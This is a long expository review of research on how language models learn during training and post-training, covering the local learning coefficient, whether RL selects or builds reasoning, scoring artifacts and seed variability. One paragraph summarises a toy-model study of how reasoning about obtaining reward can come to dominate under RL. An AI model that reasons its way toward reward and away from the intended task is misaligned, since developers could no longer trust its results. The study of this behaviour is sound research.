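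Crosscoders can reveal features that nobody thought to look for, but a list of features doesn't show how they connect to form a circuit. Bayazit and colleagues studied grammar, which is at most a component of reasoning. To study two-hop questions in the same way, researchers would need to find a feature for the bridge entity and show that the second lookup uses it.

### Measuring the loss landscape

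The local learning coefficient also requires no circuit chosen in advance. It measures how the loss responds to small changes in the weights, and in particular how degenerate the loss landscape is, meaning how many ways there are to change the weights without affecting the loss. Let V(ε) be the volume of nearby weight settings whose loss is within ε of the current loss. The coefficient is

λ = −log₂[V(ε/2) / V(ε)]

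in the limit as ε approaches zero. It is large if the volume shrinks quickly when the permitted error is halved.

For a single weight with loss w², the permitted range is proportional to √ε, so λ = ½. For two independent weights with loss w₁² + w₂², the permitted area is proportional to ε, so λ = 1. If the loss depends only on the product of the weights, as in (1 − w₁w₂)², any increase in one weight can be offset by a decrease in the other. This landscape is more degenerate, and λ is ½, the same as for a single weight.

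Nobody can calculate these volumes directly for a language model. Researchers instead sample weights close to the current ones, favouring those with low loss, and estimate λ from how much higher the average loss is:

λ̂ = nβ × (average loss of the sampled weights − current loss).

Here n is the number of training examples, and β controls how strongly the sampling favours low loss.

In *Differentiation and Specialization of Attention Heads via the Refined Local Learning Coefficient*, Wang, Hoogland and colleagues (2025) adapted this estimate to individual attention heads by varying only one head's weights at a time. They applied it throughout the training of a two-layer model without MLPs, far smaller than most Pythia and OLMo models. The curves began alike and then separated into groups that matched the heads' functions. In the second layer, heads that had memorized many common token sequences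 ended with higher values than induction heads, which follow a simple rule.

They also measured the coefficient on code instead of general text. The two induction heads had almost the same value on general text, but one had a clearly higher value on code. The researchers predicted that this head specialized in patterns common in code. Ablation supported the prediction, since removing this head did the most damage on repeated patterns with punctuation and special characters.

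The theory behind the estimate assumes that the weights are at a local minimum of the loss, which is unlikely in the middle of training. Nobody knows the true value for a transformer either, so the researchers trust the ranking of heads more than the numbers. The coefficient can indicate that a head is changing or that it matters more for one kind of text, but researchers still need ablation or similar tests to find out what the head computes.

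## How training for step-by-step reasoning changes a model

After the main phase of training, developers use post-training to turn a text predictor into a model that works through problems in writing before it answers. In supervised fine-tuning, the model learns to predict worked solutions token by token. If a stronger model wrote those solutions, the method is called distillation. In reinforcement learning (RL), the model writes its own solutions, a program checks the final answers, and training makes the tokens in successful attempts more probable.

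A common RL method, group relative policy optimization (GRPO), has the model write several answers to each question and compares them with each other. If answer i earns a reward rᵢ of 1 when correct and 0 when wrong, its advantage is

Aᵢ = (rᵢ − average reward of the group) / standard deviation of the group's rewards.

Training raises the probability of answers with a positive advantage and lowers that of the others. If two of eight answers are correct, each correct answer has an advantage of +1.73 and each wrong one has −0.58. If all eight are wrong, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the question. RL can therefore reinforce a solution only after the model has found it by chance. A model that solves a problem once in 1,000 attempts produces a correct answer in only about one in 125 groups of eight.

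### Selection and construction

This dependence on the model's own attempts suggests the selection hypothesis, that post-training mostly teaches a model when to use computations it already has. According to the construction hypothesis, post-training builds computations that the base model (the model before post-training) lacks. They make different predictions:

| Test | Selection | Construction |
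|---|---|---|
| Many attempts at each problem | The base model catches up | The trained model solves problems that the base model almost never does |
| Internal components | The same components, used at different moments | New components that matter for the answer |
| Tasks that combine known skills | Improvement only where the base model can already combine them | New combinations appear during training |

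Distillation and RL may differ in whether they teach a model new procedures, since only distillation shows the model solutions that it did not write. The answer also depends on the level of description, because a procedure can be new as a sequence of written steps even if every step uses a circuit the model had before this training.

### Many attempts at the same problem

*Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (Yue, Chen and colleagues, 2025) compared base models with their RL-trained versions using pass@k, the share of problems for which at least one of k attempts is correct. If a model solves a problem with probability p on each attempt, its expected pass@k on that problem is 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ.

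Suppose a base model solves problem A 10% of the time and problem B 2% of the time, and after RL it solves A 90% of the time and never solves B. The average success rate on a single attempt rises from 6% to 45%. With 256 attempts at each problem, the base model almost certainly solves both at least once, while the trained model still solves only A.

Yue and colleagues found that RL-trained models did better on a single attempt in mathematics, programming and problems with images, but base models did better when given tens or hundreds of attempts. On one mathematics benchmark, a 32-billion-parameter base model led by about nine percentage points at 128 attempts. When they trained a model themselves, pass@1 on the training problems rose from 26.1% to 42.5%, while pass@256 fell.

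With so many attempts, a base model might get the right number from faulty reasoning. The researchers therefore read the solutions to the hardest grade-school problems that each model had solved. The base model had at least one valid chain of thought for 24 of its 25 problems, and the RL-trained model for 23 of 25. The programming results are also hard to explain by luck, because a program has to pass a set of tests. The trained model's less varied answers don't fully explain the reversal either. It still fell behind when the researchers sampled from it more randomly to match the variety of the base model's output.

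These results favour the selection hypothesis for the RL methods of early 2025, in models of up to 32 billion parameters. They do not set a limit on what later systems can do, and Yue and colleagues leave open whether much longer training would change the outcome. By contrast, a distilled model solved more problems than its base model at every number of attempts, as the construction hypothesis predicts.

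*How New Reasoning Strategies Emerge in RL Post-Training* (2026) reports a newer experiment that found construction under RL too, in a setting where the researchers knew everything the base model had learned. It used an invented grammar in which each symbol stands for one or more strings. If P stands for "ab" and Q for "Pc", a model can contract "abc" to "Pc" and then to "Q". A small transformer was pretrained only on single steps like these, so a jump straight from "abc" to "Q" would be new, and a program can check whether it is valid.

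According to *RL Post-Training Builds Compositional Reasoning Strategies*, a transformer pretrained in such an environment and then rewarded only for correct final answers solved problems that the base model rarely solved even with many more attempts. The transformer first got better at single contractions, then began to merge several into one step and reused the valid merged steps. Rejection fine-tuning, in which a model imitates its own successful attempts, helped early on but then levelled off. Models trained this way tried many shortcuts, but a large share were invalid.

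This is the best evidence that RL can construct new reasoning steps, because the model cannot have learned these shortcuts from web text. RL produced the merged steps only if the model had learned in pretraining to arrange single steps into procedures for reducing a string. Practice with the single steps alone was not enough. Merging contractions into one written step also suggests that the model computes more before it writes, though it could have memorized the common shortcuts one by one.

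### Steering a base model

Counting correct answers can't show which computations produced them. Venhoff, Arcuschin and colleagues (2025) tested selection more directly in *Base Models Know How to Reason, Thinking Models Learn When* by trying to make base models reason without changing their weights.

They first used sparse autoencoders to sort the sentences in a trained model's reasoning into 5 to 15 categories, such as checking a result or setting a subgoal. For each category, they found a steering vector, which pushes the base model toward that kind of sentence when added to its activations. They then built a hybrid in which the base model writes the text while the trained model runs alongside it. Wherever the two models disagree about the next token, the trained model's activations determine which vector to add.

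If RL mainly teaches a model when to use its existing abilities, this hybrid should recover most of the improvement. For models with 32 billion parameters, accuracy on a set of 500 competition-style mathematics problems was:

| Post-training | Base model | Base model with steering | Trained model | Gap recovered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RL | 61.1% | 81.8% | 95.8% | 60% |
| Distillation | 61.0% | 66.4% | 97.5% | 15% |
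| Worked solutions, then RL | 60.9% | 66.3% | 98.3% | 14% |

Across three benchmarks, the hybrids recovered about 76% of the gap for the four models trained with RL alone and about 11% for the five whose training included worked solutions. The researchers steered only about 5–12% of tokens in the RL hybrids. Venhoff and colleagues conclude that RL mainly teaches a model when to use mechanisms it already has, while distillation also changes the mechanisms.

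Control experiments on two of the RL models showed that the choice of vector mattered. The full method recovered about 77% of the gap on two of the benchmarks. Choosing categories at random reduced this to 20–28%, and replacing the vectors with random directions made the models perform worse than they did without steering.

The comparison between RL and distillation is harder to interpret at 1.5 billion parameters, because the distilled model started from a base model specialized in mathematics and the RL-trained model started from a general one. But the 32-billion-parameter models shared a base model and scored nearly the same, and they still differed in recovery. Venhoff and colleagues acknowledge that low recovery could also mean their method failed to find the right vectors.

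In the hybrid, the trained model still processes the text and determines when to intervene, and the vectors were fitted to its predictions. The hybrid also doesn't explain how that model detects when to check a result. The experiment supports the view that the base model can carry out the steps, but RL may have built the mechanism that selects between them.

### New heads, or heads newly in use

In *Thinking Sparks!*, Park, Jeong and Kang (2025) looked directly for new parts in the model. They estimated how much each connection contributes to the model's output, kept the connections that contribute most as a circuit, and compared the circuits before and after post-training. They called an attention head "emergent" if it appeared only in the post-training circuit.

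Supervised fine-tuning of a 1.5-billion-parameter mathematics model added many such heads. About half appeared within the first 100 steps, and most remained until the end of training. GRPO added fewer, which appeared and disappeared as the reward rose and fell. This difference is consistent with the steering experiment, although GRPO added many more heads when the researchers repeated the study on a small Llama model.

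Every head exists before post-training, and a head can be called emergent only because its contribution has passed the cut-off for inclusion in the circuit. The researchers built the circuits from the openings of answers, contrasting phrases like "Okay, so I have this problem" with the base model's more formal style. Some of the heads may therefore control how an answer begins and have little to do with solving the problem.

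Ablation gave mixed evidence about whether emergent heads contribute to reasoning. In a distilled model with 1.5 billion parameters, removing them lowered the score on a 30-question competition from 30.0% to 26.6%, a difference of one question. In the 7-billion-parameter version, a similar ablation raised the score from 40.0% to 53.3%. Removing about ten emergent heads from the fine-tuned model brought its scores close to zero on most tests. Such a collapse is not specific to reasoning heads, however, because removing heads from a circuit for trivia questions also reduced the smaller distilled model's score to zero.

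Other studies suggest that much of the model stays the same. A survey by Hu, Gu and colleagues (2026), *Towards a Mechanistic Understanding of Large Reasoning Models*, cites evidence that pretraining largely determines which layers matter most for mathematics, and that the same layers remain the most important afterwards. It also reports that reasoning models make effective use of about as many layers as their base models, so they seem to improve by writing more tokens rather than by doing deeper computation for each one. These findings concern whole layers and do not rule out new circuits within them. Crosscoders could compare a model before and after post-training in finer detail.

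### Combining known skills

Researchers disagree most sharply about composition, the combining of skills a model already has. In *From f(x) and g(x) to f(g(x))*, Yuan, Chen and colleagues (2025) taught a model invented string functions, then used RL to train it on combinations of them. For example, if f reverses a string and g doubles its first letter, g(f("cat")) is "ttac". The model could then handle combinations it had not seen, including ones with more functions than any in its RL training. The ability also transferred to a different task, as long as the model already knew that task's individual skills. Next-token training on the same data produced none of these results.

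In *Select and Improve*, Krishnamurthy, Huang and Rajaraman (2026) reached a more restrictive conclusion. They trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model on arithmetic modulo 11, replacing the numbers with arbitrary symbols so the model could not rely on familiar sums. In some problems, the model had to apply a list of operations to a starting number and give the result; in others, it was given the result and had to find the starting number.

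The worked solutions for fine-tuning used a forward method, which applies the operations in order, or a backward method, which undoes them from the end. Each method can solve both types of problem, but it is much easier to use on one of them. After fine-tuning on problems with 2–5 operations, the researchers applied RL and tested the models on problems with 6–9:

| Methods shown in fine-tuning | Before RL | After RL on short problems | After RL on long problems |
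|---|---|---|---|
| Forward only | 57.0% | 48.0% | 58.3% |
| Backward only | 24.5% | 18.4% | 50.8% |
| Both | 47.0% | 60.0% | 95.7% |

Within about 40 steps of RL, the model that had seen both methods learned to match the method to the problem. This is a clear example of selection, which was impossible for the other two models because each had only one method. No new method appeared in any run, but RL on longer problems improved the existing ones. For example, the backward-only model rose from 38.9% to 96.0% on problems that asked for the starting number.

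The researchers then chained several problems so that each answer fed into the next. RL on chains of three to five parts helped only if fine-tuning had included chains of two. Without those examples, the model could solve the individual parts but did not get better at the chains. Krishnamurthy and colleagues note that this result is in tension with the findings of Yuan and colleagues.

The difference may come from how GRPO works. Yuan and colleagues' model apparently began training on combinations of two functions, which it could sometimes get right by chance. If a model almost never completes a chain of three, its groups of eight answers are nearly always all wrong, which gives it no training signal. Nobody has tested this by giving both models the same starting point.

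The most recent study, *Compositional Reasoning in Language Models under Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (He, Li and colleagues, 2026), compares training on separate skills with training on combinations of them. The skills were operations on data structures, such as inserting an item into a list. The study used RL to train one copy of a 4-billion-parameter model on single operations and another on sequences of operations, for the same number of steps. The training problems had lengths of 5–10, and the test problems had lengths of up to 30.

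Training on sequences improved performance on sequences and generally preserved or improved performance on single operations. Training on single operations transferred poorly to sequences. It gave little or no improvement over the base model when sequences mixed insertions with deletions, and two models from other families showed the same pattern. The gap between the two kinds of training was widest on a task that splits into branches and later merges their results. All versions of the model did almost perfectly on the task's individual steps, but the version trained on single steps soon fell to near zero on the whole task as the problems grew.

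Small errors add up over a long sequence. A model that performs each operation correctly 95% of the time completes ten in a row only 60% of the time, and at 99% it completes them 90% of the time. Improving single operations should therefore help somewhat. He and colleagues add a second cause. In a sequence, the model has to work on the states its earlier operations produced, and practice on separate operations may never cover those states. The comparison may favour sequences slightly, since each sequence gives the model more practice operations in the same number of training steps.

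Earlier and smaller reports fit this asymmetry. *OMEGA* (2025) found that RL on separate mathematical skills improved those skills but seldom helped with problems that required both. *Composition-RL* (2026) trained models on pairs of linked problems and tested them on chains of three. A 4-billion-parameter model scored 69.4%, compared with 40.3% after ordinary RL, and a 30-billion-parameter model scored 78.4%, compared with 58.5%.

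The structure of a combination also affects when a model learns it. Park, Kaur and Arora (2025), in *How Does RL Post-training Induce Skill Composition?*, studied a game in which the player combines given numbers to reach a target. An expression such as (8 − 2) × (3 + 1) is shallow and balanced, while 8 − (2 × (3 + 1)) is deep and unbalanced because each step is nested inside another. During RL, models mastered shallow, balanced expressions before deep, unbalanced ones, and they generalized to shapes not seen in training. Accuracy stayed fragile on expressions nested towards the right. If RL only made models more likely to write long answers, there would be no obvious reason for them to learn in this order.

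Together, the 2026 results support a limited form of construction. RL can produce combinations of skills that the base model rarely or never used, provided that training rewards combinations and the base model's attempts occasionally succeed. Skills learned separately do not reliably combine on their own. These studies measured only answers or written steps, so none shows that a model formed a new circuit for passing a result from one step to the next, as the small models trained on two-hop questions did.

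### Controlling every stage of training

What a model had learned before RL is a recurring question in the composition experiments. Researchers usually cannot answer it when they start from a public model, because the developer has already trained the model on an enormous amount of text, often including worked mathematics.

In *EvoLM*, Qi, Nie and colleagues (2025) trained more than 100 models with 1 or 4 billion parameters from scratch. The models went through pretraining, continued pretraining on text from a particular domain, supervised fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. The researchers could therefore vary one stage and measure its effect on language prediction and on solving familiar and unfamiliar kinds of problems.

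Beyond a certain point, more pretraining or post-training brought diminishing returns. Continued pretraining was an important step between the two, but it could make a model forget general knowledge unless the researchers took steps to prevent this. A gain attributed to RL may therefore depend on an earlier stage of training, which researchers would miss if they studied only the finished model.

These results are consistent with both selection and construction, since a training stage can improve performance either way. Qi and colleagues released the models, data and training code, so other researchers can look for a circuit before RL and follow it through every stage. That would test construction far better than comparing two public models whose training histories are partly unknown.

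During supervised fine-tuning, a model can lower its loss by memorizing the worked solutions. By the end of training, it may reproduce nearly all of them, so its accuracy on the training questions is not very informative. Kang and colleagues (2024), in *What do Learning Dynamics Reveal about Generalization in LLM Reasoning?*, proposed looking at earlier checkpoints. Their measure, pre-memorization train accuracy, is the accuracy of a model's sampled answers to a training question before the model can reproduce the worked solution exactly.

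Suppose a model is still writing its own solutions to training questions, and it answers one question correctly in 80% of attempts but another in only 10%. Later it memorizes both solutions and scores 100% on each. Judging by the early scores, it seems to have learned a method for the first question but not the second. This difference can't be seen in the final scores because they are identical.

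Averaged over the training questions, this accuracy predicted test performance with an R² of around 0.9 or higher for two models, with 8 and 9 billion parameters, on two sets of mathematics problems. For individual questions, it also predicted how easily small changes in wording would disrupt the answer. The measure can show when fine-tuning has taught more than recitation, but not whether the model learned the method during fine-tuning or already had it.

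### Why a trait becomes commoner

Selection can also be described quantitatively without reference to a model's components. Suppose that a share p of a model's answers has some trait, such as checking the result, and that a single weight x controls this share, with p = 1/(1 + e^−x). If answers with the trait earn an average reward of R₁ and the others R₀, following the gradient of the average reward gives

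dx/dt = p(1 − p)(R₁ − R₀).

A trait becomes more common during RL if answers that have it earn more reward than answers that don't. It spreads slowly while it is rare, because the model seldom produces an example to reward. If the difference in reward is 1, a trait that starts at 10% reaches 50% after about 13 time units, while one that starts at 1% takes about 108. A sudden rise in a trait can therefore result from steady selection, without a new mechanism.

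RL can also spread a trait that doesn't cause success, as long as the trait tends to occur in rewarded answers. Krishnamurthy and colleagues found that this depends strongly on the data when they changed the mixture of problems in RL. As the share of problems suited to the forward method rose from 50% to 75% and then 90%, the share of solutions using that method rose to match. The model was still choosing a method for each problem, though someone who looked only at the solutions might have concluded that RL was teaching it forward reasoning.

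*Physics of RL* uses a toy mathematical model to study a more worrying trait, reasoning about how to obtain reward. In this model, such reasoning can come to dominate even if it is very rare at first, as long as the training tasks are diverse enough. The rarer it is at first, the more diversity is needed, and this threshold is roughly a straight line on a log-log plot. Presumably diversity helps because a general habit can earn reward in every task, while a specialized one can do so in only a few.

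Accounts of this kind can explain why a model checks its work more often, but not how it does the checking, because they describe traits rather than the circuits that produce them. The equation for p is the same whether the trait depends on one attention head or on changes throughout the network.

### When the written reasoning changes

Post-training visibly changes a model's chain of thought, but that doesn't show that the underlying computation has changed. Suppose training makes the model slightly more likely to write "Let me check" after a result. Once those words are in the input, the base model's existing circuits may produce the check that follows, so the chain can become much longer with almost no internal change. The computation could also change while the text stays the same. To tell these cases apart, researchers have to intervene on the written steps or on the activations.

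Singh, Singha and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Competence, Shrinking Reasoning*, used RL to train models on programming, grade-school mathematics and common-sense questions, and measured how much the models wrote before answering. At first the reasoning grew longer but accuracy did not improve. Then accuracy rose along with length, and finally the reasoning became shorter while accuracy held steady. After training, the models did about as well without written reasoning as with it.

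The researchers compare this to a person who first works through a task consciously and later performs it automatically. If the models had internalized the steps, that would be an example of construction. But they may have found shortcuts instead, especially since many of the questions were multiple choice. Two results support that possibility: the written reasoning became less accurate and complete as the answers improved, and performance on other kinds of task fell quickly once the reasoning began to shrink. The researchers also describe length as a surface-level measure, and their paper gives two different lists of the models tested, which makes the results harder to interpret.

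The pattern is not universal. Hu and colleagues describe studies in which reasoning became shorter during RL as models acquired basic skills, then longer as they learned to plan. The length of the reasoning is therefore not a general indicator of learning progress.

In *Final Checkpoints Are Not Enough*, Jin, Yang and Wang (2026) ran a kind of intervention that studies of length lack, using models that reason in continuous vectors instead of words. Their main method, COCONUT, starts training with written steps and replaces one more step with a vector every five passes through the data. The task was to decide which of two categories something belongs to by following a chain of statements such as "every cat is a mammal". They changed one statement in the chain so that the other category became correct, then measured how often a model that had answered the original question correctly switched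 to the new answer.

As training replaced the second and third written steps with vectors, a 124-million-parameter model's accuracy rose from 72.8% to 90.6%, while the share of its correct answers that followed an edit to the question fell from 69.5% to 28.3%. Late in training, the model was still 97% accurate when an edit left the answer unchanged but only 21% accurate when the edit changed it, so editing a question was not enough by itself to explain the errors. Replacing the vectors with random noise also affected its answers less and less. A model with a billion parameters showed the same decline in responsiveness.

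High accuracy does not show that a model reasons in the way a theory of continuous reasoning describes. Zhu and colleagues, for example, explain how continuous vectors could search a network, but even a model that can learn this search may reach high accuracy without using it. Training does not always reduce the vectors' influence, however. In Jin and colleagues' experiments on mathematics problems, the effect of adding noise to the vectors fell during training when the problems had two possible answers, but rose when the models had to produce the number themselves.

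The checkpoints also showed when the model stopped following the edits. On three-step questions, its responsiveness fell most when the researchers removed the third written step. When they delayed that removal by six passes through the data, the drop also came six passes later, which is good evidence that the removal caused it.

They then trained each vector to predict the first token of the concept that the missing step would have reached. At the end of training, 30% of the model's correct answers followed the edit, compared with 10% under the same schedule without this extra target. The model trained with the target was also more accurate. The target only partly fixed the problem, since 73% of correct answers followed the edit in a model that wrote its steps in words.

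## Tests of the measurements and of repeatability

In the experiments with continuous vectors, accuracy rose while the answers depended less and less on the facts in the question. Other measurements taken during training can also be misleading. Some researchers have therefore tested the measurements, and others have repeated the same training run many times to see which results recur.

### Sudden gains that come from the scoring

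In *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (2022), Wei, Tay and colleagues called an ability emergent if larger models have it and smaller ones do not, so that nobody could predict it by extrapolating from the smaller ones. In 2023, Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo replied that many of these apparent jumps in ability come from all-or-nothing scoring. The same scoring problem arises when researchers compare training checkpoints instead of models of different sizes.

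Suppose that a model has to write a ten-digit answer and gets each digit right with probability p, independently of the others. A test that accepts only perfect answers then measures p¹⁰:

| Accuracy per digit | 50% | 70% | 80% | 90% | 95% | 99% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whole answers correct | 0.1% | 3% | 11% | 35% | 60% | 90% |

Accuracy per digit can rise from 50% to 80% with little effect on the score, but a further rise to 99% lifts the score from 11% to 90%. A researcher who saw only the second row might look for a circuit that formed near the end of training.

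Scoring can also create an apparent order of learning. If a model performs each of two component skills correctly 85% of the time, and the errors are independent, it gets the combination right 72% of the time. With a threshold of 80%, both components count as acquired, but the combination doesn't until accuracy on each component reaches about 89%. Liu and colleagues, who used that threshold, found that most composite skills appear no earlier than their components. We should expect this order even if models need no extra training to combine skills.

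Some jumps remain even under a graded measure. Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2025) report in *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities* that Schaeffer and colleagues still classed as emergent 8% of the datasets with the sharpest jumps in BIG-Bench, a large collection of tests. Zhao and colleagues trained small transformers to add long numbers and replaced the all-or-nothing score with the highest loss on any single token of the answer. This measure changes smoothly if the loss on each token does. Even so, models that differed only in their random seed fell into two separate groups, one much better than the other. The survey *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025) likewise concludes that continuous measures smooth out some jumps but not others.

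### Sudden changes that the average loss hides

If a hundred skills each appear suddenly but at different times, their average improves almost steadily. Kangaslahti, Rosenfeld and Saphra (2025), in *Hidden Breakthroughs in Language Model Training*, looked for such hidden changes without choosing the skills in advance. They tracked the loss on each token separately, then divided every change in that loss among different directions in which the weights could move. For one direction, the contribution is roughly

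change in loss = slope of the loss in that direction × movement of the weights in that direction.

The researchers chose directions in which the slope of the loss changes fastest and added a correction for this curvature. They grouped tokens whose loss fell at similar times along the same direction.

The researchers first tested the method on a nine-million-parameter model that learned to add three-digit numbers. Some digits require a carry. In 158 + 267, the tens digit comes from 5 + 6 + 1. When they grouped tokens by their ordinary loss curves, the groups matched digit positions but not carrying, and at most 51% of the tokens in any group involved a carry. When they split the loss by direction, 97% of the tokens in one group did. About 36% of the groups based on the split loss changed suddenly after step 1,000, when the average loss had levelled off, compared with none of the groups based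 on ordinary loss. In a 40-million-parameter model trained on Wikipedia, 22 of 26 directions produced at least one group with a simple grammatical description.

These results show that a smooth curve is poor evidence of gradual learning, but they do not show that the model suddenly became able to carry. The total loss on the carrying tokens was still fairly smooth, and a sharp fall along one direction can coincide with a rise along another. For each direction, the researchers also left out the tokens whose loss rose, on average nearly half of them in the addition task, which makes shared falls easier to find. The method also needs frequent measurements. Kangaslahti and colleagues measured every 20 steps in the addition task, whereas most of Pythia's checkpoints are 1,000 steps apart.

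### A model that learned three hops slowly and four hops fast

*Behaviour Is an Incomplete Measure of Reasoning Development* (Lam-Muir, 2026) compared a model's accuracy with internal readings on multi-hop questions. The model had 30 million parameters and applied the same four layers repeatedly before answering. It trained on questions of up to two hops, then three, then four, moving to the next stage when its accuracy on held-out questions exceeded 95%. Lam-Muir trained one version on questions written in arbitrary symbols and another on the same kind of questions in English-like sentences.

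The three-hop stage took 70 epochs for the model trained on symbols and 13,055 for the model trained on sentences. That is 187 times as long, but the difference in total training was smaller because the symbolic model had taken longer to reach that stage. Judging by the epoch numbers on the checkpoints, the symbolic model mastered three hops at epoch 2,878 and the sentence model at epoch 13,991, a factor of about five. The two formats differ in vocabulary, grammar, word order and length, so we can't tell from this experiment which of these made the sentences harder. Some of the difference may also be due to chance, since only one model was trained per format.

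The sentence model mastered four hops in only eight epochs after its long three-hop stage, but this does not show that it had built a general method for following chains. During the three-hop stage it never got more than 3 of 40 four-hop questions right, and it ended the stage with none right. Nor does a short stage mean that a model can now add hops easily, since the symbolic model mastered four hops in six epochs and then needed 1,099 for five.

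Lam-Muir's preregistered classifier mislabelled the flat four-hop curve as a gradual climb. Its rule depended on the curve's highest value, and a single reading of 3 out of 40, among 1,643 readings, was enough to trigger it.

Lam-Muir also fitted a linear probe to the activations just before the answer, using only questions that the model had not yet answered correctly. The probe had to pick the future answer from 40 possibilities:

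| | Sentences | Symbols |
|---|---|---|
| Probe on the trained model | 5.6% | 10.2% |
| Score available from knowing how common each answer is | 4.8% | 4.6% |
| Probe on an untrained model | 2.5% | 4.6% |
| Uniform guessing | 2.5% | 2.5% |
| Best result from 1,000 shuffles of the data | 6.6% | 6.4% |

In sentences, the probe did only 0.8 percentage points better than guessing based on which answers were common. The significance test (p = 0.013) compares the probe's accuracy with its 2.9% average on shuffled data rather than with such guessing, so it does not show that the small advantage is real. The symbolic result is more convincing because no shuffle came close to it. But the probe was still wrong nine times out of ten, and it never correctly predicted 19 of the 40 answers. Lam-Muir concludes that some information about an answer is available before the model can give it, but does not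 conclude that the model has already worked out the answer or uses this information.

### Questions that leave the group once the model learns them

Lam-Muir planned to repeat the probe at successive checkpoints to see whether future answers became easier to read, but concluded that the design could not produce a meaningful curve. The probe included a question only while the model still got it wrong, so questions dropped out as the model learned them.

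Suppose a probe can read the future answers to 50 easy questions 20% of the time and to 50 hard ones 5% of the time, for an average of 12.5%. Once the model learns the easy questions, they leave the group and the average falls to 5%, although no answer has become harder to read. Even if the probe improved from 5% to 10% on the hard questions, the average would still fall from 12.5% to 10%.

Following a fixed set of questions would avoid this problem. Lam-Muir looked for a set that stayed eligible from one checkpoint to the next and included at least two questions for each of the 40 answers. No such set existed, even for two checkpoints in a row. One checkpoint later, 54.6% of eligible questions were still eligible, and 8.9% had left because the model had answered them correctly. Learning therefore explains only part of the turnover, but that part makes the curve depend on the outcome being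 studied. Before seeing the symbolic results, Lam-Muir decided not to report a curve and ruled out repairs such as smoothing or looser requirements.

Selection can also work in the other direction, when questions enter the group because the model has learned them. Jin and colleagues' study of continuous vectors counted only questions the model answered correctly, and that group grew during training. The added questions could have lowered the share of answers that followed an edit to the question, even if the model treated the questions already in the group as before.

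We can put an upper limit on the possible bias here, assuming that the test questions stayed the same. At first, 72.8% of the answers were correct and 69.5% of those followed the edit, so about 51% of all answers were correct and followed the edit. At the end, the model got 9% of all questions wrong. Even if all of those errors came from that 51%, about 41% of all answers would still be correct and follow the edit, which is 45% of the correct answers. The observed 28.3% is much lower, so the model must have changed how it answered many questions that it had already got right.

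### Untrained networks and leftovers

An untrained network is a useful control because nothing a tool finds there can result from the network's learning. In Lam-Muir's symbolic format, a probe on an untrained network picked the right answer nearly twice as often as uniform guessing would. Random weights scramble the input but don't erase it, so a probe can still use regularities in the data.

Biderman and colleagues cite evidence that two popular tools, sparse autoencoders and saliency maps, also give plausible results on untrained networks. A saliency map highlights the parts of an input that most affect the output. Such results may reflect patterns in the text or the researcher's expectations rather than anything the model has learned. Anyone who studies Pythia can easily check for this by running the same tool on the checkpoint from before training.

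Comparison with an untrained network cannot detect structures that formed during training and then stopped being useful. For example, the selective neurons in image classifiers are a remnant of early training. Because they developed through learning, this control would have made them look more important.

### Models that agree on familiar data and differ on new data

A leftover may determine a model's answers on unfamiliar inputs. Li, Kaufmann and colleagues (2025), in *Can Interpretation Predict Behavior on Unseen Data?*, trained 270 small transformers to judge strings of brackets. Every training string was either properly nested, such as "(())", or had unequal numbers of opening and closing brackets. A model could therefore succeed by checking the nesting or by comparing the two counts. The string ")(" separates the two rules because it has equal counts but is not properly nested.

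All the models reached at least 99% accuracy on familiar kinds of strings. On strings like ")(", most followed either nesting or counting, but a small third group accepted any such string that began with an opening bracket. The third group cannot have used that rule on familiar strings, because it would have accepted half of the incorrect ones. All the models in this group had one layer and were trained without weight decay. Similar models that ended up counting often matched the third group's accuracy at some stage of training. Li and colleagues therefore suspect that an early circuit survived in the third group, and that these models learned to suppress it only on familiar strings.

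The researchers also tested whether attention patterns on familiar strings could predict which rule a model would follow on new ones. All the new strings, and some of the incorrect familiar ones, such as "())", contain positions where more brackets have closed than opened. Some attention heads distinguished these positions, called violations here, from the rest by giving them more or less attention. One type of head always attended to violations. A more common type attended to violations if the last bracket was one, and otherwise to the other positions. Models with either type were more likely to follow the nesting rule on new strings.

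The researchers then made every head attend equally to all earlier positions. Models with heads of the first type became worse at applying the nesting rule, as expected if those heads helped implement it. Models with the more common type improved, so those heads had been interfering with the rule even though their presence predicted that a model would use it. In another 79 models, which turned statements into questions, the presence of a head that attended to the main verb's auxiliary predicted that the model would use the grammatically correct rule, but ablating such heads changed almost nothing.

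Biderman and colleagues cite this study as confirming a link between a mechanism and a behaviour. The link is predictive, but for most of these heads it is not causal in the expected direction. *Transformers are uninterpretable with myopic methods* (2023) had already shown that readable attention patterns can mislead on bracket tasks, because a transformer can pass the information through its residual stream, value weights or MLPs instead.

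Ablation results can also depend on the data. Making attention uniform lowered accuracy on familiar strings by only 0.6% on average. A researcher who tested only those strings would have concluded that the attention patterns hardly mattered, but they had large effects on new strings. Li and colleagues suggest that backup circuits compensate on familiar data but become unreliable on other data.

### How much depends on the random seed

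Zhao and colleagues trained 200 models of each size on addition, changing only the random seed. The training problems had up to 35 digits and the test problems had 40. At many sizes, some models succeeded and others failed, with few in between. As the models grew, the share of successful ones rose gradually, but the most common outcome jumped from failure to success. A researcher who trained one model of each size might see a sudden jump or a steady improvement, depending on the seeds.

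A real threshold existed, but at a smaller size than the jump suggested. Successful models first appeared at three layers when the researchers varied depth, and at two heads per layer when they varied width. Most models of those sizes still failed.

The researchers lacked the resources to train a large model hundreds of times. Instead, they took Qwen2.5, a pretrained language model with 0.5 billion parameters, randomly reset its last attention layer and output weights, and trained 80 versions of it further. One-tenth of the training data came from MMLU, a multiple-choice test with four options per question. Some versions then scored close to zero on MMLU, and the rest scored about 25% or more. Guessing gives 25%, so the two clusters, though real, mostly reflect whether a version had learned to answer with a letter and provide little evidence about reasoning.

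Clusters like these make it risky to compare single runs. If 60% of runs learn a skill under each of two treatments, one run of each will give opposite results 48% of the time. Now suppose a researcher blocks part of a model and the skill fails to develop in all three runs. If the skill appears in 60% of ordinary runs, this would happen by chance about 6% of the time. If it appears in nearly all of them, even one failure is some evidence that the block had an effect. The researcher therefore needs to know how often ordinary runs learn the skill.

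### Which description of a circuit survives

When researchers do repeat a run, they have to decide what counts as the same circuit. Trott (2025), in *Toward a Theory of Generalizability in LLM Mechanistic Interpretability Research*, distinguishes five ways in which circuits in two models can correspond:

- They do the same job.
- They form at the same point in training.
- They occupy similar positions, such as the middle layers.
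- They connect to other parts of the model in the same way.
- They correspond to similar regions or structures among the weights.

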